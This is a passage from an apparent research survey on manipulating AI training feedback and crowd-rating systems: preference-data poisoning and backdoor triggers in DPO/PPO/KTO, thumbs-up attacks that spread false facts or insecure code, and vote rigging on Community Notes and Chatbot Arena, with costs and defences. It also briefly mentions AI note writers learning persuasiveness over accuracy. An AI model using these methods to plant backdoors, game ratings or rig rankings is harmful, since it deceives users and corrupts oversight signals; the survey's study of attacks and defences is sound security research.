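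The relevant share is also of ratings, not users. If one conversation in a hundred gets a rating, a group that makes up 0.01% of users and rates every conversation supplies about 1% of the ratings. In the theory of strategyproof RLHF, the developer chooses the pairs and each rater judges the same number of them. Chatbot users decide what to ask and how often to rate, so an enthusiast can have much more influence than an ordinary user even when rating honestly.

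The median remedy estimates each rater's weights separately, so it requires a record of which ratings came from the same person. A company that removes the link between ratings and identities before training, as Anthropic does, can't apply the remedy unless it does the calculation before removing the link. With only a few ratings per person, the estimates would be poor anyway.

The classifier in Hardt and colleagues' theorem treats every input separately, so a group can influence only the inputs it alters. A reward model shares parameters across prompts, so a group's ratings could affect scores on prompts it never rated, or honest ratings on other prompts could outweigh the group's. The theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger. It also leaves out the other reward signals and the pre-release tests, which should make manipulation harder.

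Training that repeats every few hours gives a group another opportunity to influence the model. Hardt and colleagues show that a group can steer a model to any target if it can see the current model at every training step and adjust its data in response. This is possible only if the honest data don't pull too strongly against the group at any point, and if the group can supply data that outweigh this pull. Cursor's five-hour cycle gives outsiders a version of this opportunity, since anyone can use the new model and respond to it, but they would see the model only after each release, not after each training step.

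## Laboratory experiments that train models on manipulated ratings

It takes experiments to find out whether a few ratings on unusual prompts will change a language model's answers to everyone else. Researchers have falsified ratings, trained a model on them, and checked how its answers changed. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker can edit the training data or, like an ordinary user, can only write prompts and rate the answers.

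### Attackers who can edit the data

Developers often get their comparisons from contractors or outside collections and can't check the source of every one. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who had altered a small part of such a collection. They tested 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Their main training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

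The attacks were backdoors, meant to make the model misbehave only when a prompt contained a trigger, here a short everyday sentence at the end. In four of the eight scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, so the researchers had another AI model work the subject into the preferred answer in 3% of the comparisons. In the other four, the attacker wanted answers that were less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to instructions, and mostly got this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of the comparisons.

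For the first four scenarios, Fu and colleagues measured how much more often a model mentioned the name when the trigger was present, compared with a model trained on clean data. The average increase ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally. In the other scenarios, an automatic scorer's helpfulness ratings fell by 21 to 58 points, but its honesty ratings fell by at most 12.

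Larger models were not reliably safer. The increase was 78 points for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 and 8 points for the smallest. Llama 2 showed the opposite pattern, with an increase of 12 points at 13 billion parameters and 67 at 7 billion. The results also varied with the target and the trigger. The same Llama 2 model mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more often. With Llama-3-8b, a different trigger raised the increase for Tesla from 6 points to 97, so a model that resisted the standard trigger may still be vulnerable to another one.

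Fu and colleagues also varied the share of bad data from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relationship. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the fitted formula is

log(frequency of the name) = 143.37 × (share of bad data) − 7.41,

using natural logarithms. Each additional percentage point of bad data therefore multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The model would mention Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no bad data, 0.25% with 1% and 4.5% with 3%. The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of bad data can change a model's behaviour substantially. Their own formula doesn't support this for very small amounts, since 0.1% of bad data would only raise the frequency from 0.06% to 0.07%.

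Their test with dates is more worrying. They marked the bad examples with the years 2024 and 2025 and the clean ones with 2022 and 2023. Llama-3-8b scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts with the clean years and 27 with the bad ones. It also scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year appeared in the training data. A search of the data for known triggers would therefore miss part of the problem.

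Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, asked whether DPO is easier to attack than the older kind of RLHF, which trains a reward model and then uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had earlier estimated that an attacker could plant a backdoor against PPO by manipulating about 4% of the comparisons, adding a trigger to the prompt and swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues got a similar effect against DPO by manipulating 0.5%, or about 212 of 42,537 comparisons.

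The researchers first trained a model on the clean data, used it to find the 212 most influential comparisons, and altered those. Because they didn't pick the comparisons at random, the result doesn't mean that DPO is eight times easier to attack in general. The table gives GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's answers were after five passes through the data.

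| Share of comparisons altered | Chosen at random | Chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When the comparisons to poison were chosen at random, DPO also needed about 4% of them. Rando and Tramèr found that picking the comparisons with the largest reward gaps didn't help against PPO, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages make it harder to attack by selecting comparisons. So DPO seems more vulnerable, but only to an attacker who has the whole dataset and can train a copy of the model. Using a different model to select the comparisons may not be enough, since the most influential 0.5% for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 had almost nothing in common with either.

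Attacks without a trigger were much harder. To make Mistral 7B more harmful in general, the researchers had to alter about 25% of the comparisons, even after choosing the most influential ones, which they consider impractical. This result fits the theory that shifting all of a model's answers takes far more data than teaching it to respond to a rare signal.

### Choosing fewer labels and attacking several stages

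Research in 2026 made these attacks more efficient. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, looked for the fewest labels an attacker must flip to make a model match a chosen target. They used a simplified form of DPO in which the model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features.

If the model gives probability q to the label on a comparison, training on that comparison pushes the model towards the label with strength proportional to 1 − q. If the attacker flips the label, training pushes the model the other way with strength proportional to q. The difference between these pushes does not depend on q, so each flip adds a fixed push in a fixed direction. The attacker has to find a set of flips whose pushes add up to the total needed to reach the target.

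In their setup no single push can be longer than 2β, where β is one of the training settings. This gives a minimum:

number of flips ≥ (length of the total push needed) / 2β.

If the total is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. A developer could use this minimum to rule out some attacks, but only in the simplified model and only for targets they have thought of. An attack may need far more flips than the minimum, because the available pushes might not point in useful directions. Finding the best set of flips is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues developed two approximate methods. In their tests on artificial data and a public set of human preferences, success depended on how the features of the comparisons overlapped. Their attacker knows the entire dataset, which no chatbot user does.

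Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attackers who can tamper with both the tuning on example answers and the preference learning that follows it. In the first stage, the researchers planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Altering 2% of the examples that teach models to refuse such requests was enough for the backdoor to succeed more than 90% of the time after that stage. Preference learning on clean data then reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

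The backdoor remained, however, and a small amount of bad data in the second stage could revive it. The researchers tested several mixtures on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO.

| Altered refusal examples, first stage | Altered comparisons, second stage | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and fourth rows as equal budgets of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples is only about 22 examples. These bad examples in the first stage therefore had as much effect as a third of the bad comparisons. The effect was stronger with PPO. Altering 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect alone, but it succeeded on the larger models when the first stage also contained bad examples. Even the combination failed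 on the smallest model.

A company could test its ratings for manipulation, find the effect negligible, and still have a problem if somebody has tampered with its other data. The people who tamper with the ratings and the other data don't have to know about each other. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger in each of the two training stages, both triggers made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO more harmful, although the trigger from the later stage had much more effect.

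Most of these backdoors need somebody to type the trigger, which limits how much they can harm ordinary users. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attack triggered by a topic instead. It aimed to make the model express a negative view of AI whenever a conversation touched on the subject, even if nobody had asked for an opinion. With 10% bad comparisons, the attack became more successful on both models tested. Both models also improved on a benchmark of helpful and harmless behaviour, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have seen no sign of the attack.

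### Attackers who can only write prompts and click

The attackers in all these experiments can write answers or change other people's labels, but a chatbot user can do neither. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much someone can achieve with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The paper is also in the programme of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

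Users can reward only the answers that a model gives, but they can ask it to say particular things. The researchers' simulated attacker does this with a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give an ordinary answer or one that the attacker wants to spread. When the model produces the second answer, the attacker gives it a thumbs-up.

The attack works well only when the model is unsure between the answers. If the model almost never gives the wanted answer, the attacker rarely gets to reward it, and if it almost always does, each reward changes the model very little. In the simplest case, the model gives the wanted answer with probability p, and a thumbs-up pushes it towards that answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p. The average push per prompt is therefore proportional to p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

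This would affect other people, who never ask the model to choose between two prepared answers, because training changes parameters that the model also uses for other prompts. Training makes the words of the rewarded answer more likely after similar prompts, regardless of why the model gave that answer. If the prompt mentions an invented animal and the rewarded answer describes it as real, some of the change will carry over to other prompts about the animal. More should carry over the more closely the attacker's prompt resembles the question that other users will ask. The theory of collective action leaves this effect out.

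Hillel and colleagues tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on a similar model, Qwen 2.5-7B. Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains on single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons. In the standard training set of 2,000 ratings, 10% were hostile, and the rest came from a public collection that stood in for ordinary users' feedback.

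The researchers assembled the prompts, answers and hostile ratings with a program rather than collecting the ratings through a working chatbot. They checked separately that models would produce the answers the attacker wanted when prompted. Qwen did so 47% of the time, Zephyr 68%, and GPT-5, a far more capable model, 43%. This suggests that stronger models will also give the attacker answers to reward, but the researchers didn't train GPT-5 on the results.

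After training, they asked the models ordinary questions without the attacker's instructions. For the main test, they invented two animals and had the model choose between a statement that treated one of them as real and a statement that didn't. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question that ordinary users would ask. An attacker who could write the training examples directly raised this to 97%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at about 60% throughout.

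| Test | Attacker's control | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Training data | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animals | Prompts and ratings | 51% or 65% (5% before) | No effect with up to 2,000 hostile ratings |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 81% (34% before) | No effect with up to 2,000 hostile ratings |
| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | 53% | 60% |
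| Invented animals, with DPO | Prompts and ratings | 11% | 5% |

The last column is much less alarming than the one before it. With 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, 10% to 40% of them hostile, models that answered freely about the animals or the news went back to the answers they gave before the attack. False answers appeared only with 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, and then in 16% of cases. The researchers call this result preliminary and expect that enough hostile ratings would overcome the model's earlier knowledge. They may be right, but few attackers could supply half of a company's ratings.

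Insecure code was the exception. The attacker rewarded programs that skip the check on a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection. With only 200 hostile ratings, the model skipped the check in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. If so, attackers may find it easiest to change a model's habits, such as which library it recommends or which safety step it leaves out. A user who doesn't read code closely would be unlikely to notice such a change.

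The DPO result also weakens the main finding. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to those under KTO and conclude that the problem isn't specific to one training method. Their wording leaves it unclear whether 11% is the final rate or an increase, but either would be far below 51%. The attack can therefore have some effect under DPO, but the choice of training method can matter a great deal, and companies rarely say which method they use for user ratings.

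### Whether the number or the share of bad ratings matters

Hillel and colleagues used the false news test to find out whether ordinary ratings dilute hostile ones. They invented four headlines, including one about a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and varied the number of hostile ratings from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones up to 10,000. With 100 hostile ratings, the increase in false answers was already statistically significant. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of hostile ratings, not their share.

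The model had chosen the false headlines 34% of the time before any attack. Hillel and colleagues argue that this makes their results conservative, because the attack had to work against a noisy starting point. But it could just as well have made the attack easier, because a model that already leans towards a false headline needs less of a push. The same number of hostile ratings raised the rate for invented animals only from 5% to 51% or 65%. A chatbot that looks up share prices before answering would probably be harder to fool than the model was in either case, although the experiments did not test one.

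*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) makes a similar claim about the text and example answers that models learn from before preference learning. This seems to conflict with a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, that an attacker who adds comparisons to a preference dataset must add a number proportional to the dataset's size.

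The two results probably describe different goals. The proof concerns an attacker who wants to replace the model's whole way of answering, which the honest data counteract. In the false news test, the ordinary ratings came from a general collection and had little to do with the headlines, so adding more of them did little to counteract the attack. In the terms of Hardt and colleagues' bound, the signal was rare. If thousands of honest users had been rating answers about the same share index, they might have outweighed the attacker. Hillel and colleagues didn't test this case, which matters most for popular subjects. For obscure subjects, such as a small company or product, the number of hostile ratings may well be what matters.

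### What this shows about deployed models

The experiments by Hillel and colleagues establish that ratings on a model's own answers can change what it tells other people. Before them, a company could reasonably have assumed that thumbs-up clicks affect only tone and style. The experiments don't establish that a stranger could do this to a commercial chatbot. The model was small, and the training set had only 2,000 ratings. Most of the large effects come from tests with only two possible answers, and nobody tried to filter out the hostile ratings. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and say they have contacted the major providers.

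Some of these differences, such as model size, may matter less than they seem to. PoisonBench found no general rule that larger models resist poisoning better, and GPT-5 gave the wanted answers about as often as the small models did. Other differences probably matter a lot. The effect of 200 clicks could disappear among OpenAI's other reward signals or in Cursor's large batches, and none of these experiments reproduced those conditions.

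None of these researchers reports a confirmed case in which outsiders changed a deployed language model by manipulating its ratings. Companies publish little about their rating data, so a successful attack might go unreported or unnoticed. The closest thing to real-world evidence is OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, but the ratings that seem to have contributed to it were honest and came from a very large number of users.

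### Defences in the experiments

Hillel and colleagues tested no defence. Their hostile prompts contain the claim the attacker wants to spread, so a company could try discarding ratings on conversations in which the user dictated the answer. A filter that looks for particular wording would probably fail, since varying the wording barely affected the attack. A broader filter would also discard honest ratings from people who had asked the model to repeat or edit a text.

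Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three ways of finding bad comparisons in the data, all borrowed from research on image classifiers. One looks for examples that stand apart in the model's internal representations, and another looks for clusters of examples that push training in unusual directions, but neither separated the bad comparisons from the clean ones. The third removes the examples that the model fits worst, on the theory that bad data contradict the rest, and it also missed most of the bad comparisons. Removing the 10% that the model fit best caught about 60% of the comparisons that the attacker had chosen by influence. It missed most of those chosen at random or by another method, and a developer wouldn't know which method an attacker had used.

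Changing the training method helped a little. Fu and colleagues compared five methods on the same attack against Llama-2-7b. IPO, which is meant to reduce overfitting, did best and lowered the attack's average success from 30 points to 23. But the model trained with IPO also behaved less like a clean model when the trigger was absent. The attack scored 29 against rDPO, which is designed for data with random labelling errors, almost the same as against ordinary DPO. This may be because random errors partly cancel out, whereas an attacker's errors all push the model in the same direction.

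*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO to close this gap when the attacker can flip a limited number of labels. The developer has to guess that limit. The defence is also designed for flipped labels, but the attacker in the chatbot setting adds their own ratings, on prompts they choose, rather than flipping other people's.

Developers can also limit how far preference learning can move a model from its starting point. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that tighter limits made their backdoors less effective, although they would presumably also reduce what the model learns from honest feedback. Another option is to train on clean data after a suspect stage. Sanderson and colleagues found that this suppressed the earlier backdoor almost completely, as long as no later data were bad.

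Developers can do without people's ratings for tasks whose answers a computer can check. Sanderson and colleagues point to GRPO, which can score a model's answers by fixed rules, such as whether a sum is right, so an attacker has no preference labels to falsify. This works well for mathematics and much of programming, but the rules would have to include a security check to catch code that runs correctly but is insecure. Fixed rules can't replace ratings when the developer wants to know what people like.

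## Tests on public crowd-rating systems: Community Notes and Chatbot Arena

Two public systems allow more realistic tests of false ratings than small models trained on assembled data do. Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking programme on the social network X, publishes its scoring code and ratings. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare AI models, has released about 1.7 million votes. Researchers can run the scoring on these votes, add false ones and see what changes without touching the live site.

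### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers who think a post is misleading can write a short note with sources, and other volunteers rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X shows the note to everyone only if it wins support from volunteers who usually disagree with each other. A ranking method that rewards this kind of agreement rather than the number of votes is called a bridging algorithm. Meta built its own notes programme on X's open-source algorithm, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*, so a weakness in the method could affect Facebook and Instagram too.

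The core of the algorithm is a formula that predicts how each volunteer will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n).

"Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- μ, the overall average tendency to rate notes as helpful, which comes out at about 0.17 on X's data
- i_u, the leniency of this rater compared with others
- i_n, the helpfulness of this note, which decides whether X shows it
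- f_u and f_n, the viewpoints of the rater and the note, as positions on a single scale. If both are on the same side of zero, their product raises the predicted rating, and if they are on opposite sides it lowers it.

The Community Notes algorithm receives no information about raters' politics. It chooses the scores for raters and notes that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large scores. The resulting viewpoint scale typically matches political orientation, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). X shows a note if its helpfulness score is above 0.40 and its viewpoint score isn't too extreme.

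Once the raters' viewpoints are known, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, with each rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and their rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's viewpoint. The note's helpfulness is the height of the line where the viewpoint is zero, minus the average of 0.17.

Suppose two equally large groups rate a note, one at viewpoint −1 and the other at +1, and no rater is unusually lenient or harsh. If one group rates the note 1 and the other rates it 0, the line crosses viewpoint 0 at 0.5. The score is 0.5 − 0.17 = 0.33, so the note stays hidden even though half the raters liked it. If both groups rate it 1, the line is flat and the score is 0.83. Real scores are lower because the raters' leniency averages another 0.17 and the penalties shrink every number a little.

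The penalties matter most when only one side rates a note. Suppose that everyone who rates it is at +1 and likes it. A flat line at 1 fits these ratings perfectly, but so does a steep line that is much lower at the middle, and the algorithm picks the line with the smaller penalty. The published penalty strengths are 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.03 for viewpoint, so explaining the support as shared opinion adds a much smaller penalty. The best fit gives the note a viewpoint of about 0.69 and a helpfulness of 0.14, and no number of further votes from the same position can raise its helpfulness above that. The protection is weaker against groups nearer the middle. With everyone at 0.5, the helpfulness score could reach 0.37, just short of the threshold.

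This makes Community Notes much harder to flood than an ordinary poll. A Sybil attack, in which one person runs, say, a thousand identical accounts, will mostly cause the algorithm to score the note as partisan. But a group can still vote notes down, or make its accounts appear to disagree with one another.

### Voting helpful notes down

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, used simulated data to study how often the scoring goes wrong, because nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note. They invented notes and raters with known helpfulness and viewpoints, generated ratings from them, and ran X's code on those ratings. Each simulated dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed among the notes as unevenly as on X.

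In a small test in which everybody rated every note, the code hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With realistic, patchy ratings, it hid 30% to 40% of them, even though every rater was honest.

The researchers then added dishonest raters, who voted normally on poor notes and the opposite way on good ones, without coordinating with each other. When these raters made up about 12% of the total, the system hid every helpful note and published only unhelpful ones.

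X's code has a filter that should prevent this by dropping raters whose votes match the final verdict on notes less than two-thirds of the time. The filter worked when dishonest raters were a small minority. Once they made up around 12% of raters, they began to determine the verdicts, so their votes matched and the filter kept them. Honest raters would presumably start to fail the filter instead.

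A second kind of attacker voted down only the good notes that leaned one way, as a party's supporters might to protect their own side's posts. Suppression was noticeable when about 5% of raters were dishonest and complete at about 20%. The share of targeted notes visible to the public fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes that leaned the other way were unaffected. The attackers needed fewer people when honest raters were polarised or rated mostly notes from one side. Depending on these conditions, attackers had to make up 5% to 19% of raters to hide nine-tenths of the targeted notes.

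These shares are less alarming when converted to numbers of people, since 12% of the roughly 1.15 million raters in X's June 2025 data would be about 138,000. But the simulated attackers rated randomly selected notes, while real attackers can all rate the same one. The relevant share is then of that note's raters, who may number a few dozen. The simulation therefore shows how much general dishonesty the system can tolerate, and it probably overstates how many people it takes to hide one particular note.

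At least one group has tried coordinated rating on the live site. Columbia Journalism Review described a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers, that had posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine on X. A note correcting the claim reached "Helpful" status in about three hours. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its status. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and a second one. The timing suggests that the campaign worked but doesn't prove it, since a displayed note attracts many new raters and can lose its status without any campaign.

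Suppression is hard to spot because most notes are never shown, even without an attack. In October 2026 the watchdog NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of a sample of posts with false claims about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. Honest disagreement could explain all of that. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes on one side. They add that this requires an independent way to tell which side a note is on, because the algorithm's own estimates become unreliable during an attack.

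### Manufacturing agreement

Getting a bad note displayed is harder than hiding a good one, because the note needs support from raters with opposing viewpoints. Selvam and colleagues showed that one person can supply that support from both sides. The algorithm infers an account's viewpoint entirely from its past votes, so someone with several accounts can vote as one side would with some and as the other side would with the rest, then have them all rate the same note helpful. The algorithm then counts those ratings as agreement between opposing sides.

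They simulated the first step with 100 accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes from X's public data. The accounts were spread between about −0.4 and 0.4 on the viewpoint scale, which covers much of the range of real users. For the second step, they took real notes less than two weeks old (X locks a note's status after that) and calculated how many extra ratings would lift each one above 0.40.

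| Notes with a score below | Share that fewer than ten ratings could lift, with accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | The same, with accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X labels these "Not Helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main estimate is that fewer than ten ratings could lift up to 10.7% of the notes in the lower half. That figure assumes accounts at the extremes of the scale. Some real users hold such positions, but the simulated accounts didn't reach them, and with the positions they did reach, the figure is 7.0%. The table shows that so few ratings can almost never lift a note that raters on both sides dislike, but can easily lift one that was already close.

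They also estimated that an attack would cost about $30.50 per note. X requires raters to have a verified phone number, and a cheap American prepaid plan costs about $3 a month, so ten accounts cost $30. Ten votes at ten seconds each add about 50 cents at California's minimum wage. The estimate leaves out some of the work. If each account first had to rate 100 other notes, the same wage would add about $50, and X also requires accounts to be six months old. But an attacker could reuse the accounts on other notes, which could lower the cost per note. Either way, the sum is small compared with what a company or a campaign might pay to discredit a post.

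The paper also shows that a "Not Helpful" vote can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose 20 raters, all at −0.5, like a note, and then someone further out on the same side, at −1, rates it "Not Helpful". The best-fitting line now rises from a low point at −1 to a high one at −0.5, so it is steeper and crosses the middle higher up. The extreme rater's dislike makes the note look less partisan, so the moderates' support counts as better evidence of quality. With the published penalties, scaled by the average of about 69 ratings per note, this one vote would raise the score from about 0.30 to 0.33. The effect occurs only when the existing raters are tightly clustered, and Selvam and colleagues describe it as rare. Still, it means that moderators can't identify a note's promoters just by looking at who voted for it, because a "Not Helpful" vote may be intended to raise the score.

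### The check against solicited ratings

X has added a filter as a defence in response to this research. Volunteers can rate any note, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes, through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. The filter recalculates a note's score from these solicited ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note.

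This raises the attacker's costs because they can send accounts to a note but can't make X ask those accounts for their opinions. If X asked one eligible account in a hundred, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts for ten of them to receive the request, raising the cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. Stricter identity checks or a higher threshold would also make attacks more expensive, but they would shut out honest volunteers or delay good notes, while the sampling filter lets everyone keep rating as before.

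The 1% rate is only an illustration, and the hundredfold increase comes from the cost model, not from a trial of the filter against attackers. The filter can hold back a note that a group has pushed up, but it can't restore a good note that a group has voted down. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of votes would be enough to bring down many displayed notes, at least under the core formula. X has only modest protection against this. In some cases a displayed note keeps its status until its score falls below 0.39 instead of 0.40. Another rule could help an attacker, because many "Not Helpful" tags, such as a complaint about missing sources, raise the score a note needs from 0.40 to 0.50.

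Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, the company behind X, and the lead author had been an intern there. They therefore knew enough to design a realistic defence and had the authority to install it before publishing the attack, but they were also judging a defence they had built. Truong and colleagues, at Indiana University, have no such connection, but they tested a different attack and their paper predates the filter's publication.

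Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation only adds the attacker's votes to a fixed set of ratings. On the live site, a note that reaches "Helpful" status becomes much more visible, more people rate it, and a bad one may soon disappear again. The simulation also leaves out some of X's checks. X looks for accounts that often vote together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side. The first two checks should catch accounts that an attacker reuses, but the last does little because the attack relies on having accounts on both sides.

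Other simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. The researchers chose the attacker's votes one at a time instead of searching for the best combination, and they didn't let the accounts build a reputation for harshness, which would have given their praise more weight. So $30.50 isn't a reliable estimate of what an attack on X would cost today, and the real figure could be higher or lower. The work does show that a bridging algorithm can't by itself distinguish real disagreement from faked disagreement.

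Manipulation of these systems matters mainly because accounts are cheap, and AI may make them cheaper. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, examined the planned expansion of Meta's notes and warned that AI makes it easier to create and run networks of accounts, The Decoder reported. Meta's programme may also be easier to overwhelm because it published only around 900 notes in its first six months in the United States.

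### Ratings that train the AI writers

Since September 2025, X has let developers connect AI programs that write notes, but only people rate them. The most productive of these programs is X's own Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that from September 2025 to March 2026, the 24 active AI accounts together wrote only 7.4% of all notes. X displayed 18.0% of their notes, compared with 8.9% of those by humans.

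The idea of training on the ratings, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, came from *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* by Li, De and colleagues (2025), a group that included X staff. A reward model would predict how different kinds of volunteers would rate a draft, combine the predictions into a helpfulness score with the bridging formula, and reward the AI for drafts that score well. The group warned that an AI could learn to write notes that are persuasive without being accurate, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody, and that the volume of its notes could overwhelm the volunteers.

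The Community Writer uses ratings at nearly every stage:

- X trained one of its two writing models, a version of Grok, on what volunteers had previously found helpful.
- A second customised model predicts whether volunteers will accept a draft, and rejects those that look likely to fail.
- Another filter compares each draft with the writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures, and rejects drafts that repeat a specific mistake.
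- After publication, a deletion model checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that seem unlikely to succeed.

Because of the first three stages, a vote on one note can affect notes the voter never sees. If a group consistently voted down notes on some subject, the writer could learn to avoid the subject or write about it differently, which would be a form of feedback poisoning. The damage is limited because people still rate each new note before X displays it, and false notes from a badly trained writer would have difficulty getting past volunteers on both sides. But this check doesn't detect when the writer has learned not to propose a note.

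The deletion model is probably the easiest stage to exploit. It can withdraw a note after only three or four ratings if it is confident enough, and after five it needs less confidence. Early deletion is a sensible way to save volunteers' time, since a note effectively needs ten ratings to succeed, and the Community Writer uses only 22% of all ratings to produce over half of the displayed notes. But a few quick hostile votes might remove an AI-written note before most volunteers see it, whereas a human-written note would stay up and could recover. The model does take raters' viewpoints into account, so votes from one side alone may not be enough. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes for the company, didn't test any of these stages against hostile raters.

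Even honest ratings depend on more than a note's accuracy. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X, and 13% of its notes reached "Helpful" status, compared with 18% of human-written notes. The R Street Institute found the reverse. One likely reason for the AI writer's lower rate is that its notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which X's algorithm penalises. A model trained on "Helpful" status would therefore learn partly from how early a note appeared and how many people saw the post.

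X also limits how many notes each AI account may submit, and raises the limit with the account's success rate, which is the number of notes volunteers rated "Helpful" minus the number rated "Not Helpful", divided by the total. At 10% an account can submit 50 notes a day, and at 20% it can submit 500. This keeps spam out, but it also lets raters influence what the AI writers work on. In Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the developer of an independent bot that corrects election rumours describes adding health topics to improve its success rate. Notes about body odour did well, but notes on the safety of COVID vaccines got a very hostile response.

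This can happen without coordination, but a coordinated group could exploit it. If the group voted down every note on a subject, the AI accounts that cover it would lose their allowance and have a reason to move to other subjects. This would be closer to capture than to a single act of manipulation, because the effect would last as long as the group kept voting.

X has since tested Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note when a user asks for one and volunteers refine it through ratings and suggestions, according to Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*. A suggestion carries much more information than a rating, so it gives both honest and dishonest volunteers more influence over the text.

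### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, two unnamed AI models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. The site has no bridging algorithm. It ranks the models by a score, calculated with essentially the same formula that reward models use to score answers.

Chatbot Arena's main protection is anonymity, because people who don't know which model wrote an answer can't favour it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this protection weak. Models word their answers differently, and a simple classifier that counts words could tell with about 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer to a prompt chosen in advance. The site discards votes when a model reveals its name, but the classifier doesn't need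 the name.

They then simulated an attacker who votes whenever the target model appears and abstains otherwise. They used the site's past votes and assumed the attacker would identify the target correctly 95% of the time.

| Change in rank | False votes needed | Comparisons the attacker must request |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 3,127 | 206,000 |
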